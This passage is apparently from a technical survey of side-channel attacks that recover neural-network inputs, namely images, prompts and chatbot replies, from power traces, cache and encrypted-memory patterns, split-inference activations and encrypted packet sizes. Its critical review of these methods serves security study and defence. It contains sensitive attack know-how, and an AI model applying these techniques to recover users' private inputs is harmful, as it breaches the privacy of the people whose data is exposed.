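*Power2Picture*, by Huegle, Gotthard and colleagues (2023), used the same kind of sensor but replaced the threshold with a generative convolutional network that produces the picture from the power measurements. According to Etim and colleagues, the network reconstructed MNIST digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. A learned network can in principle recover shades that a threshold discards. But both image sets are simple and uniform, so these results do not show how well it would handle ordinary photographs.

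### Brain scans from a simulated chip

*PowerGAN* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) attacked a different kind of hardware, the analog in-memory accelerator, which stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to a cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, so the memory itself does the multiplication. The currents from cells on the same wire add together.

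Wang and colleagues simulated a 28-nanometre accelerator. They modelled its memory cells on real devices but did not record power traces from a working chip. The victim network marked tumours on brain scans of 256×256 pixels. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the hardware design but not the network, can run their own brain scans through the chip to collect training data, and can make the chip finish one image before starting the next.

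This chip leaks more than Hamming weight because it processes the eight bits of each input one at a time. The attacker can multiply the power at each step by the place value of that bit and add up the results:

P = P₀ + 2P₁ + 4P₂ + … + 128P₇,

where P₀ is the power for the lowest bit and P₇ the power for the highest. If a circuit processes all eight bits together, the attacker can't give them different weights and is left with a count of the ones. Here, 127 and 128 again produce almost equal totals. Each total still combines all the pixels under the kernel, so the resulting map looks like a blurred version of the scan.

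Wang and colleagues made one such map from the power of the memory array and another from the energy used to convert its currents into digital values. They then added noise with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the largest value in the map. At 20%, the inside of the brain disappeared, leaving an outline of the skull filled with noise.

To recover the scan, they used a conditional generative adversarial network. Its generator, a U-Net, turns the two noisy maps into an image. Its discriminator receives the maps with either the real scan or the generated image and classifies each small patch as real or generated, which encourages fine detail. They trained the network for 200 passes over 3,143 images.

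The reconstructions restored the overall structure of the brain and the tumour region, even at 20% noise. Some folds in the brain's surface were blurred or missing, and the network added folds that were not in the original. Wang and colleagues present four example scans and no numerical score, so it is unclear how often the attack would reconstruct a tumour accurately.

Wang and colleagues may also have made the task easier by splitting the images at random. The scans are horizontal slices, with many from each patient, so neighbouring slices of the same brain could appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by patient would better test the attack on people whose scans were not used in training.

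Measurements from a manufactured in-memory chip have also allowed recognisable reconstructions, so the leak is not just a product of the simulation. But the 20% figure describes noise added to the processed maps, and it doesn't directly show how much noise in a real measurement the reconstruction can tolerate.

### Colour photographs from a shared FPGA

In 2026, Etim and colleagues extended on-chip sensor attacks to colour ImageNet photographs of 224×224 pixels, the input size of many image classifiers. They assumed that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and much of its circuit design, and can tell when the first layer starts. The victim circuit occupied about 16% of the FPGA's basic logic units, and the sensor took less than 7% of the chip's logic.

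How much colour the attacker recovers depends on whether the victim processes the red, green and blue channels in parallel or in sequence. A fast accelerator processes them in parallel, so the sensor records one aggregate trace. If the channels contribute equally to it, a pure red pixel and a pure blue one look the same. The attacker gets a greyscale picture and must use a neural network to guess the colours. A smaller accelerator may process the channels in sequence, so the attacker gets a separate trace for each and can recover colour directly.

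Etim and colleagues interpreted the traces in two ways. In their pixel-value attack, they assumed that power rises with brightness, so they could read a picture directly from the trace. They call this an optimistic bound because it works only to the extent that brighter pixels cause more switching. Across all 256 pixel values, the correlation between brightness and Hamming weight is 0.61, so the assumption partly holds, but it fails badly for pairs such as 127 and 128. Their Hamming-weight attack has a firmer physical basis because power depends on switching bits, not on brightness itself.

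The researchers tested the pixel-value attack on five photographs. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.10 to 0.34 with separate channels and 0.12 to 0.37 with an aggregate trace and artificial colouring. Separate channels gave a lower error for three photographs, about the same for one and a higher error for the fifth. The artificial colour looked plausible but made the pictures no more accurate on average.

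In tests with simple patterns, the sensor recovered large black and white areas well but made obvious errors on finer checkerboards. Smooth gradients came out as separate bands of grey. Etim and colleagues attribute this to the sensor's limited precision. Hamming weight could be another cause, since it has only nine levels and does not rise steadily with brightness.

### Recognising a photograph from its Hamming weights

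The goal of the Hamming-weight attack is to identify what a photograph shows. Etim and colleagues replaced each pixel in the ImageNet training images with its Hamming weight multiplied by 31, then trained five kinds of classifier on the results. They chose 31 to spread the nine levels over the normal brightness range. This factor is also very close to the 255/8 in the posterior mean above, so the images are almost exactly the best pixel-by-pixel estimates when all pixel values are equally likely.

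They first tested the classifiers on exact Hamming weights, calculated in software for 50,000 images that were not in the training set, and then on nine photographs recovered from real sensor measurements. The table gives the share of the software images that each classifier identified correctly at its first guess, and the number of the nine photographs it got right. For the two architectures with more than one saved version, it shows the version trained longest.

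| Classifier | Exact Hamming weights | Measured photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 74.2% | 2 of 9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 68.2% | 4 of 9 |
| VGG-19 | 63.6% | 3 of 9 |
| Vision Transformer | 59.3% | 2 of 9 |
| MobileNet V3 | 58.6% | 1 of 9 |

The software results are surprisingly good. ConvNeXt identified 84.1% of the original photographs, and only about ten percentage points fewer when it had just the Hamming weights. A single pixel becomes very ambiguous, but a classifier can combine thousands of them and learn what the false edges look like. These results are an upper estimate of the same classifiers' accuracy on measured data, because no real sensor reads every Hamming weight perfectly.

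The hardware results are much weaker, though still far better than the one-in-1,000 rate expected by chance. Etim and colleagues also chose nine atypical photographs: three with the highest contrast, three colourful ones with high contrast, and three with the lowest contrast. At least one classifier identified each of the six high-contrast photographs, but none identified any of the low-contrast ones. An attacker who doesn't already know what a photograph shows also can't tell which classifier is right.

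ConvNeXt did best in software but got only two of the nine measured photographs right. With so few photographs this could be chance, but a mismatch between training and attack probably contributed. The classifiers learned from perfect Hamming weights, but the attack gave them noisy, distorted ones. Training them on examples with realistic sensor noise might narrow the gap.

### How favourable the conditions were

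The victim circuit contained only one filter of the first layer, with a 3×3 kernel for each colour, while the first layer of VGG-19 has 64 filters. No other part of the network and no other user's circuit was running. In a complete accelerator, their activity would affect the same supply voltage.

Etim and colleagues also slowed the victim's clock to 25 MHz, so their 50 MHz sensor took two readings per clock cycle. Accelerators on cloud FPGAs typically run at 100 to 300 MHz. If the victim ran at 200 MHz, the same sensor would take only one reading every four cycles.

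Etim and colleagues increased the circuit's power consumption according to the Hamming weight of each pixel, because their board was not designed for side-channel measurements. They argue that this enlarges an existing leak rather than creating a new one. But if the added consumption follows Hamming weight by design, the experiment can't show how closely an unmodified convolution's power consumption follows it.

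Etim and colleagues also subtract the average brightness from every pixel before the convolution, which adds to this doubt. If their multiplier receives the result, a pixel one level darker than average enters it as −1, which a 32-bit circuit normally represents as 32 ones. The Hamming weight of the original pixel would then describe the switching poorly.

Each capture held just over a million readings (2²⁰) but covered only half an image, so the victim had to process the same photograph at least twice and the attacker had to join the halves. Copying the data off the board took about 33 minutes for a colour image. Etim and colleagues expect a faster connection to cut this to less than a second, and a larger buffer would remove the need for a second run. The slow copying and small buffer are easier to overcome than the clock speed or interference from other circuits.

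Even then, the attacker would need to share the victim's chip, which commercial clouds don't yet allow. Devices that an attacker can reach physically are a more immediate target. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks. Because the chip is a commercial product, the attack avoids the objection that researchers only attack circuits they have built themselves.

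### Where learned models come in

None of the image attacks described here uses a denoising autoencoder in the strict sense. Wei and colleagues use thresholds, a library and a search; Batina and colleagues use correlation; and Moini and colleagues use averaging and filters. Etim and colleagues use neural networks only after reading the pixels or Hamming weights from the trace, to add colour or identify the subject. They describe the network in *Power2Picture* only as generative and convolutional, which could fit either an autoencoder's decoder or an adversarial generator.

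*PowerGAN* is adversarial, but its U-Net generator is also an encoder-decoder network that learns to produce clean images from noisy measurements, so it comes closest to the translators described earlier. Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's tolerance of noise to its adversarial design, but they don't compare it with the same U-Net trained without a discriminator. The U-Net might have removed most of the noise without one, since it learned from pairs of noisy maps and clean scans.

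A denoising autoencoder could be most useful against chips with high clock speeds, which produce weaker signals. Etim and colleagues mention learned denoising as one way to extract information from these signals. An autoencoder trained with averaged practice recordings as its targets might let the attacker work from a single recording of the chip processing the private image, provided that the practice device behaves like the victim's.

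## Can memory and cache activity reveal a network's inputs?

A power trace mixes the activity of many circuits, but a memory trace records separate events, such as which part of memory a program read or whether a stored value changed. Researchers have used memory traces to reconstruct faces, chest X-rays and text. In many of these experiments, they recorded the traces with a logging tool. The results are weaker when they collect traces the way an attacker would have to.

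### Faces from an image decoder

In a 2021 study of media software, Yuan and colleagues attacked libjpeg, which decompresses JPEG images, FFmpeg, which they used to process audio, and Hunspell, a spell checker. All three read from memory addresses that depend on the data being processed. Hunspell, for example, stores its dictionary in a table and uses each word to calculate where to look, so different words lead to different addresses.

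The attacker sees these addresses only roughly. A cache typically stores memory in 64-byte lines, and the operating system manages memory in 4,096-byte pages, so a trace shows which line or page the program used but not which byte. If a table has four-byte entries, 16 neighbouring entries can share one cache line, and the attacker can't tell which of them the program used.

Decompressing one face photo produced a trace of about 338,000 records, which the encoder reduced to a code of 128 numbers. Yuan and colleagues justify such a short code with the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real photographs make up only a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. A few features, such as the direction of a face or the hairstyle, account for most of the differences between photos. Since the photo also determines how the trace varies, one short code can describe both the photo and the trace.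 Doubling the code to 256 numbers did not visibly improve the reconstructed photos, but cutting it to 32 made them much worse.

The short code, like the convolutional design described earlier, helps explain why the attack tolerates noise. Suppose realistic traces have 1,000 entries but vary in only ten independent directions. If noise is equally strong in every direction, only 1% of its variance lies in those ten, so an encoder that discards the other 990 removes 99% of the noise variance. The encoder can't distinguish the remaining 1% from the effect of a slightly different photo.

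Yuan and colleagues trained the decoder using pixel error and a discriminator that also checked whether each reconstruction preserved the person's identity. A commercial face-recognition service then matched about 44% of the reconstructions to the original photo. When a defence made the traces independent of the photo, the rate was 0.2%. Page traces worked as well as cache-line traces, although they are 64 times coarser.

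The text decoder got about 43% of the words right in image captions and about 38% in everyday conversations. When Yuan and colleagues fed it random numbers instead of a trace, it got almost nothing right. That is a weak baseline, because guessing common words would probably do better.

These results come from Pin, a tool that logs every memory access a program makes. In a real cache attack, with a spy program on the same processor core, the face-matching rate fell to between 34% and 38%, depending on the processor and cache. The victim also had to process each photo eight times, because the researchers joined eight recordings into one trace.

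Yuan and colleagues overstate their results when they describe their method as generally immune to noise. Deleting half the records from a logged trace cut the matching rate from 43.5% to 29.3%. In the real attack, running a compression program on the same core cut the rate from 36.9% to 27.6%.

A high score can overstate how much of an input was recovered. On one Intel cache, 81.8% of the reconstructed audio clips contained the right spoken digit, compared with 12% to 16% on the other caches tested. But when the researchers listened to the clips, all the reconstructions of a given digit sounded the same, although different people had spoken the originals, so the decoder had recovered the digit from the trace but not the speaker's voice.

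### Why matrix arithmetic hides its data from the cache

*CIPHERSTEAL* argues that this kind of attack works on the software that prepares a network's inputs but not on the network itself. A matrix multiplication accesses memory in a fixed order, whereas a program that looks up entry x in a table reads a different address for each value of x. Users can therefore avoid the leak in an image decoder by decoding their pictures before sending them.

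The argument holds for the multiplications in an ordinary image classifier, but not for some activation functions, and language models have several more exceptions. Before a language model runs, a tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a table, much as Hunspell looks up words. According to *OTRO* (2026), the TDXRay attack used these lookups to recover prompts with over 90% similarity.

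The model then uses each token's number to fetch a row from another table. *I Know What You Said* (2025) exploits these accesses through the processor's cache. A third table turns the model's output back into text. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) used this table to recover a model's replies. They grouped tokens that left similar cache patterns and trained a language model to turn the sequence of groups into text.

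Some models also use different weights for different inputs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and *MoEcho* (2025) shows that memory and cache measurements can reveal which ones. An image classifier that always runs all its layers uses the same weights for every input, so an attacker needs another source of information.

### What encrypted memory gives away

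*CIPHERSTEAL* finds that source in the encrypted memory of trusted execution environments. For the type that AMD uses, *CipherGuard* (2025) gives the formula

ciphertext = ENC(m ⊕ τ(P)) ⊕ τ(P),

where m is a 16-byte block of data, P is its physical address, τ(P) is a mask calculated from the address, ENC is encryption under a fixed key, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. At a fixed address only m can vary, so the ciphertext changes exactly when the data do, as *Zebrafix* (2025) points out.

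Mixing in a fresh number at every write would prevent this, but the hardware would have to store all those numbers. *Obelix* (2025) explains that the first version of SGX could store them because it protected only a small amount of memory, but the approach doesn't scale to the gigabytes a virtual machine needs.

Programmers usually defend against cache attacks with constant-time code, which performs the same memory accesses whatever the secret is. Suppose a program has to swap two different values if a secret bit is 1. A constant-time version writes to both addresses in either case, so cache activity doesn't reveal the bit. However, the ciphertexts change if the bit is 1 and stay the same if it is 0. *Obelix* describes constant-time code as particularly vulnerable to this attack. Neural networks have the same weakness because their fixed order of operations lets the attacker know which writes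 to compare.

Much of the leak in neural networks comes from ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the memory for a layer's output starts as all zeros and the layer computes −1.3, 0.4, 2.1 and −0.2. ReLU turns these into 0, 0.4, 2.1 and 0. Writing a zero over a zero leaves the ciphertext unchanged, so the attacker records 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 means the ciphertext changed.

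The vertical-edge kernel from the beginning shows how little each record contains. A patch with rows of 10, 10, 200 gives 570, and a patch with rows of 10, 10, 11 gives 3. Both results are positive, so both count as a change. A flat patch gives 0, and ReLU turns the negative result of a bright-to-dark edge into 0, so neither counts. The attacker can tell from the record that a patch gets brighter from left to right, but not by how much. But a network applies many kernels at many positions, and the attacker collects such a record for each.

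The amount of leakage also depends on the software that runs the network. Glow compiles networks into standalone programs in which almost every layer leaks. TVM, another compiler, often merges ReLU with the preceding convolution, which removes many of these writes over zeros. But it later copies the results into other memory that also starts out as zeros, and the leak reappears there.

### From a string of bits to a picture

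The attacker runs practice pictures through the victim's network and records a binary trace c for each. *CIPHERSTEAL* then recovers pictures in two steps. The first step uses a translator T, an encoder-decoder network trained to produce the picture x from its trace c. Its output, h = T(c), is blurred because the trace doesn't determine every detail. This step is enough for handwritten digits, but faces, X-rays and ordinary photographs usually remain unrecognisable.

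The second step looks for a sharp picture that would explain the blurred one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture x given h is

p(x | h) = p(h | x) · p(x) / p(h).

Since h is known, p(h) is the same for every candidate, so the most probable picture x is the one with the largest p(h | x) · p(x). The first factor measures how well x explains h, and the second measures how realistic x is.

Two more networks stand in for these factors:

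1. A blurring network I receives a clean practice picture and learns to produce the blurred version that T makes from that picture's trace. If its errors are Gaussian, p(h | x) is largest where ‖h − I(x)‖² is smallest.
2. A generative model G, trained on the attacker's own pictures, turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture G(z). Searching only among such pictures rules out meaningless arrangements of pixels.

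The attack then adjusts z step by step to minimise

‖h − I(G(z))‖²,

and the final G(z) is the reconstruction.

This formula leaves out part of Bayes' rule because it treats every picture G can produce as equally realistic. If z follows a standard Gaussian distribution and I's errors have variance σ², finding the most probable z requires an extra term, σ²‖z‖², which favours typical pictures. Yuan and colleagues instead use a discriminator to keep the search among valid pictures. They chose generative adversarial networks for G partly because these come with a discriminator, and found that these networks worked better than diffusion models.

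A sharp result can still be wrong. Suppose a picture has two pixels, I averages them, and h is 5. If G can produce (0, 10), (10, 0) and (3, 3), the search rejects (3, 3), whose average is 3. The other two fit h equally well, so the search may return the wrong one.

### Why learn to remove detail?

A network could instead learn to turn h directly into a sharp picture. Yuan and colleagues argue that this would generalise poorly because the missing detail depends on what the picture shows. Learning to restore a cat's ears doesn't help restore a car's wheels. Which kinds of detail get removed, however, depends mainly on the victim network's task. For example, a network that recognises people may ignore which way a face is turned, and the blurring network can learn to ignore it in every photo.

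Blurring is also a mathematically simpler function to learn, because each picture has only one blurred version, while many pictures can share the same one. Separating the steps saves work too. G depends only on the attacker's pictures, so the attacker can reuse it against any network that processes the same kind of image and train only T and I for each victim.

The argument is plausible, but it covers only the second step. T still has to learn a direct mapping from traces to pictures, and any detail it gets wrong misdirects the search that follows. Yuan and colleagues also don't report a comparison with a network trained to add the detail directly, so we can't tell from their results how much the Bayesian approach helps.

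Some of the failures show the generator's limits. Among 500 reconstructed faces that the researchers inspected, the clearest errors were missing caps and lettering. A face-recognition network has little need to pass on such details, and they are rare in face photos, so neither the trace nor the prior supplied them.

### What the attacker has to know

*CIPHERSTEAL* requires no knowledge of the victim network's structure or weights. It does require practice pictures of the same general kind, such as chest X-rays for a network that diagnoses chest diseases. Yuan and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge about the classes, or categories, that the victim network handles:

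- A full-knowledge attacker has pictures from every class, though not the victim's own pictures.
- A partial-knowledge attacker has pictures from only some classes, such as the digits 0 to 4 when the network handles 0 to 9.
- A zero-knowledge attacker has none from those classes. In the tests, this attacker had the digits 5 to 9 when the network handled 0 to 4, or only healthy X-rays when it diagnosed diseases.

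The name "zero knowledge" is misleading, since even this attacker can run pictures through the victim's network and record the traces. The attacker also has to train the attack separately for each network. It still worked after further training had changed about 80% of a network's weights, but it failed on a different network.

The zero-knowledge results on digits are good evidence that T can handle unfamiliar classes, but they barely test the generator, because digits don't need that second step. The X-rays test it better. The victim network made the same prediction for the reconstruction as for the original in 78.1% of cases when the training images showed only healthy lungs, and in 90.1% when they covered half the diseases.

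### What the success rates measure

Yuan and colleagues' main measure is prediction consistency, which is how often the victim network predicts the same class for the original picture and the reconstruction. The baseline is one divided by the number of classes, so 10% for ten digits, 20% for five and about 7% for 14 diseases. This assumes all classes are equally common. If one diagnosis made up 40% of cases, an attack that always produced a picture of that disease would score 40%.

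Some networks, including those for face recognition, output a list of numbers instead of a class. For these networks, a reconstruction counts as a success if the network's output for it is closer to the output for the original than the output for one randomly chosen picture is. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time, so a score of 98% on faces is much less impressive than 98% on ten digits, where guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

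Prediction consistency can't distinguish a reconstruction of the actual input from a generic example of its class. An attack that returned the same image of a 7 for every 7 would score perfectly. A second test, similarity, places the original among 99 other pictures from the same class and checks whether the reconstruction resembles the original most. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

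Yuan and colleagues report success rates above 90% in half of their more than 100 settings. The settings use six network designs. The 13 networks they describe are combinations of a network, a dataset and a level of attacker knowledge.

Every result above 90% comes from emulated traces. The researchers had planned to use SEV-Step, a tool that follows a protected program one instruction at a time, but it didn't work with the current firmware, so they logged the memory writes with Pin instead. They found that the two tools gave identical records for programs that SEV-Step could handle. For the real traces they used CipherLeak, a coarser tool that records only the last writes to each page of memory. The table compares the emulated and real traces for networks compiled with Glow.

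| Pictures and attacker's knowledge | Prediction baseline | Same prediction, emulated | Same prediction, real | Similarity, emulated | Similarity, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, full | 10% | 97.9% | 67.1% | 98.3% | 37.9% |
| Digits, partial | 10% | 95.3% | 57.8% | 96.5% | 37.7% |
| Digits, zero | 20% | 98.1% | 64.3% | 97.9% | 38.1% |
| Chest X-rays, partial | 7% | 90.1% | 52.2% | 84.5% | 26.3% |
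| Faces, zero | 50% | 98.3% | 77.7% | 87.3% | 51.2% |

The drop isn't due to the traces alone, because the real tests used a larger network, a Vision Transformer. The real results are still far above chance. The similarity score for faces is the most striking. A reconstruction could be matched to the right photo out of 100 about half the time, even though the attacker had no photos of those people.

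To simulate SEV-Step missing some writes, Yuan and colleagues kept only one in every 64 emulated records. For a full-knowledge attacker, prediction consistency on digits was still 83.9% with traces from an early layer, but 60.3% with traces from a deep one. Later layers reveal less about the picture because their features are more abstract.

The full-knowledge result on digits fell from 97.9% to 66.8% with emulated traces from PyTorch, a popular framework that runs networks without compiling them into a standalone program. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to PyTorch's parallel threads, which write to memory in an order that varies randomly.

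### Copying the network with stolen pictures

If a network also trains inside the protected environment, its training pictures leak in the same way. Yuan and colleagues reconstructed these pictures, labeled them with the victim network, and trained a new network, the surrogate, on the labeled pictures. With emulated traces from compiled networks, the surrogate gave the same label as the victim network for over 98% of new digits, while agreement was 85.4% with real traces and full knowledge.

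This is good evidence that an attacker can copy a network, but not that the reconstructions are accurate. In one test on TensorFlow, another popular framework, only 49.3% of the reconstructed training pictures led to the same prediction as the originals, yet the surrogate agreed with the victim 96.7% of the time. The surrogate can still learn from a reconstruction that shows a 3 instead of a 2 if the victim labels it a 3.

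### Reading words from skipped weights

Language models that skip unnecessary work leak a similar binary trace, which an attacker can observe without using ciphertext. When ReLU sets a unit to zero, the weights that would multiply its output have no effect, so some software doesn't read them. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked such a system inside Intel's TDX. A malicious host can block access to the memory pages that hold these weights and see which pages the software tries to read, which shows whether each unit was active.

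The attacker knows the model's weights and can therefore calculate which units each possible token would activate. The attack ranks all tokens by the probability the model assigns them given the text recovered so far, then picks the first whose pattern matches the trace. *CIPHERSTEAL* uses the same rule. Here p(h | x) is 1 if the pattern matches and 0 if it doesn't, so the product p(h | x) · p(x) is largest for the most likely matching token. The vocabulary has at most 256,000 tokens, so the attack can check candidates one by one, which would be impossible with pictures.

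Monitoring 100 units in the first layer was enough to recover prompts and replies almost perfectly from five models. Every score was above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts and gives 1 for a perfect match. With fewer units, more tokens share a pattern, and the choice between them depends on which one the model rates as most likely. One reconstruction from 40 units changed "19 April 1984" to "19 April 2001", and another from 30 units changed November to September. Both errors read naturally, so an attacker would have no reason to suspect them.

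The attack's success depends on where the computation runs. When Jo and colleagues assumed that the busiest half of the units ran on a graphics processor, where the attacker couldn't observe them, the score for one model fell to 0.03, even with 400 units monitored. Three of the other models still gave perfect reconstructions from 50 units.

Zeros can also leak information through the ciphertext when the victim doesn't overwrite anything. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses an AMD command that lets the host move a protected page to another physical address. Blocks with the same content produce the same ciphertext at the same address, so the host can find out which value is most common. In a sparse language model that value is likely to be zero, and the positions of the zeros reveal something about the tokens.

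## Can activations or encrypted traffic reveal what a user sent?

Some services send partial observations over a network as part of their normal work, so an attacker can obtain them without measuring a chip or its memory. A phone may run the first layers of a model and send the results, called activations, to a cloud server. These activations are computed directly from the user's picture or prompt. A chatbot sends its answers in encrypted packets, but anyone along the route can see each packet's size.

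### Splitting a network between a phone and a server

In split inference, the user's device runs the first few layers of the network, f, on a private input x. It sends the resulting numbers, called activations, h = f(x), to a server that runs the remaining layers. The device avoids most of the computation, and the server does not receive the raw input.

Activations are much more useful than a power trace for reconstructing an input. They contain no noise unless the device adds some, and the server's operator often knows f exactly, because many services build on public models.

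He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model inversion attacks against collaborative inference*, devised a set of attacks on such systems. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, sort these and later attacks by what the attacker knows:

- An attacker who knows the weights of f can search for an input whose activations match h. The search minimises distance(f(x), h) + λR(x), where R penalises unlikely pictures. He and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, a simple prior that favours smooth images.
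- An attacker who can only run inputs through f can collect pairs of pictures and activations, then train an inverse network to turn activations back into pictures.
- An attacker who can do neither must first build a substitute for f from a collection of activations.

The inverse network works like the translators for memory traces, but takes activations as input. If it is trained on squared error, its ideal output is again the posterior mean, so it blurs details that the activations don't determine.

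### Why depth and noise make inversion harder

Suppose an input feature has mean 0 and variance 1, f multiplies it by s, and the device adds noise of variance 0.01 to the result. Dividing the noisy activation by s recovers the feature with an error variance of 0.01/s². If the feature and the noise are both Gaussian, the best estimate, which also uses the prior, has an error variance of 0.01/(0.01 + s²).

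| Factor s | Error after dividing by s | Error of the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |

The exact texture of a wall does little to help a network recognise objects, so the network's deeper layers can shrink such details to almost nothing, and a little noise then hides them. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) measures this effect layer by layer using the perturbation amplification factor. A high value means a small change in the activations corresponds to a large change in the inferred input.

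A prior that relates features to each other can recover part of what the noise hid. For example, if the feature with s = 0.1 has a correlation of 0.9 with another feature that the activations reveal exactly, the second feature alone would leave an error variance of 0.19. Combining it with the noisy activation reduces this to 0.16, compared with 0.5 without the second feature. A denoising network uses correlations among many features at once, but it can't recover an unusual detail that the noise has hidden.

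### DRAG: searching with a diffusion model

DRAG uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, as its prior. Diffusion generates a picture by repeated denoising, and DRAG steers each step towards the observed activations:

1. The denoiser estimates the clean picture from the current noisy one, using Tweedie's formula.
2. The attacker runs this estimate through f and measures how far its activations are from h. The noisy picture itself would be unsuitable because f learned from clean images.
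3. The gradient of this distance shows how to change the picture so that its activations come closer to h, and the attacker includes that change in the next denoising step.
4. The attacker adds back a little noise and repeats the step several times before moving on to a lower noise level.

Stable Diffusion does all this on the short internal code of an autoencoder, whose decoder then produces the picture.

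Lei and colleagues tested the attack on 30 photographs, each 224×224 pixels, and assumed that the attacker knows the weights of f. The table compares DRAG with a trained inverse network on CLIP-ViT-B/16, a widely used image model with 12 layers. The structure score compares local patterns of light and dark at several scales. The content score compares the features that a separate image network extracts from the original and the reconstruction. Both scores equal 1 for a perfect match.

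| Split after layer | Structure, inverse network | Structure, DRAG | Content, inverse network | Content, DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The inverse network did better than DRAG at the earliest split, where the activations almost determine the picture. At deeper splits it did slightly better on structure but much worse on content, which reflects the trade-off between producing an average picture and a sharp sample. The content score may exaggerate DRAG's advantage, since blur alone can make a picture's features differ from those of a photograph.

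Lei and colleagues also combined the two methods by adding some noise to the inverse network's output and then refining it with DRAG. For activations taken after layer 12, this raised the structure score to 0.73 and the content score to 0.95. For attackers who can only query f, *DIA* uses a diffusion model as the inverse network and conditions it on the activations.

DRAG relied more on its prior when reconstructing inputs from activations after layer 12 than after layer 0. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on bedrooms, the structure score after layer 0 was 0.97, slightly higher than before. After layer 12, the structure score fell from 0.67 to 0.40, and the content score fell from 0.93 to 0.72.

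Lei and colleagues tested a defence that removes some of the activations, but not one that adds noise. The defence's strongest setting reduced DRAG's content score after layer 12 to 0.32. The removed channels had unusually small values, so the attacker could recognise them and leave them out of the comparison with h. This raised the score to 0.76, because the false zeros no longer distorted the search and the prior could fill the gaps.

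### Recovering prompts from hidden states

A language model's activations, usually called hidden states, are easier to invert in one respect, because a prompt consists of tokens from a finite list and an attacker can check a guess exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in the type of model behind most chatbots, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states.

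Its algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt one token at a time. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can try possible first tokens until one produces the matching hidden state, then do the same for each later token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens takes at most 10 million checks, although there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of that length.

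The proof applies to exact hidden states. It doesn't establish how far apart the states of two prompts are, so noise can still make them indistinguishable in practice.

Fan and Wang search for all the tokens at once. Their attack, ActInv, starts with a random list of numbers for each token and adjusts the lists until they produce activations that match the observed ones. It then replaces each list with the nearest real token. They assume the server has the model's weights and the user's device runs the first five blocks. On general questions and medical consultations, the attack recovered at least about 98% of the tokens for most of the ten models tested, and about 92% in the weakest case.

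On Qwen3-8B, a decoder trained to predict tokens from hidden states scored 43%, compared with 99.5% for ActInv's search. The search took 7.2 minutes per prompt, while the decoder took 0.22 minutes, not counting its training. The search is probably more accurate because it can run each guess through the client's layers and correct it, while the decoder predicts the tokens without this check.

The decoder's score also depends on the model and on how many of its layers run on the user's device. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple attacker recovered about 59% of tokens with two layers on the device, 44% with four and 35% with eight. The paper describes these figures as a lower bound, because the attacker ignored the fact that neighbouring words have to make sense together.

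ActInv also became less accurate with depth. Fan and Wang made the task harder by setting half of the activations to zero, then tested different splits of a small Qwen3 model. The share of recovered tokens that were correct fell from 99.8% after two blocks to 77.7% after seven. They suggest that each block loses information and makes the search harder. If different prompts always produce different hidden states, the exact states lose no information about the prompt. Information can still be lost when half of the activations are zeroed, because deeper blocks may leave smaller differences between prompts, which are easier to erase.

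Noise had little effect until it was strong. On the same small model, 94.5% of ActInv's tokens were correct at a noise level of 0.1, but only 3.6% were correct at a level of 1. The stronger noise also made the chatbot useless. When asked why some people enjoy being scared, it explained investment returns. ActInv still reached 78.7% accuracy on a small Falcon3 model at a noise level of 1, perhaps because that model's activations are larger compared with the noise.

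An imperfect reconstruction can still reveal what a user sent. ActInv reconstructed "such as by watching horror movies" as "suchental by watching horror movies" from activations with half the values removed. A reader can immediately correct that error, and so could a language model trained to repair damaged text.

### What packet sizes give away

Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Web encryption hides the content of each packet but adds only a constant to its size. If a packet holds one token, its size minus the constant gives the token's length. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token, so the increase in size from one packet to the next gives the new token's length.

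The sentence "I have an itchy rash." has token lengths of 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word and treating the full stop as a token. "I need an extra hour." has the same lengths in the same order, so even perfect measurements of packet size cannot distinguish the two.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Was Your Prompt?* that English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so a sentence with one unknown noun of each length already has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. But most of these completions are nonsense, and few of the rest resemble a chatbot's answer. The attacker therefore wants the most likely text that fits the observation, as in the attack on a language model's skipped weights. In that attack, the attacker could check one token at a time, but here a wrong word often fits just as well as the right one, so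 the attacker needs the surrounding sentence to choose between them.

### A language model trained to fill gaps

Weiss and colleagues treated the task as translating lengths into English, and started from T5, Google's encoder-decoder language model. T5's developers first trained it on a denoising task. They deleted about 15% of the tokens in ordinary text, usually a few in a row, put a numbered marker in each gap and trained the model to write the missing words. For example, they might delete "some cream" and "twice" from "Try applying some cream to the rash twice a day".

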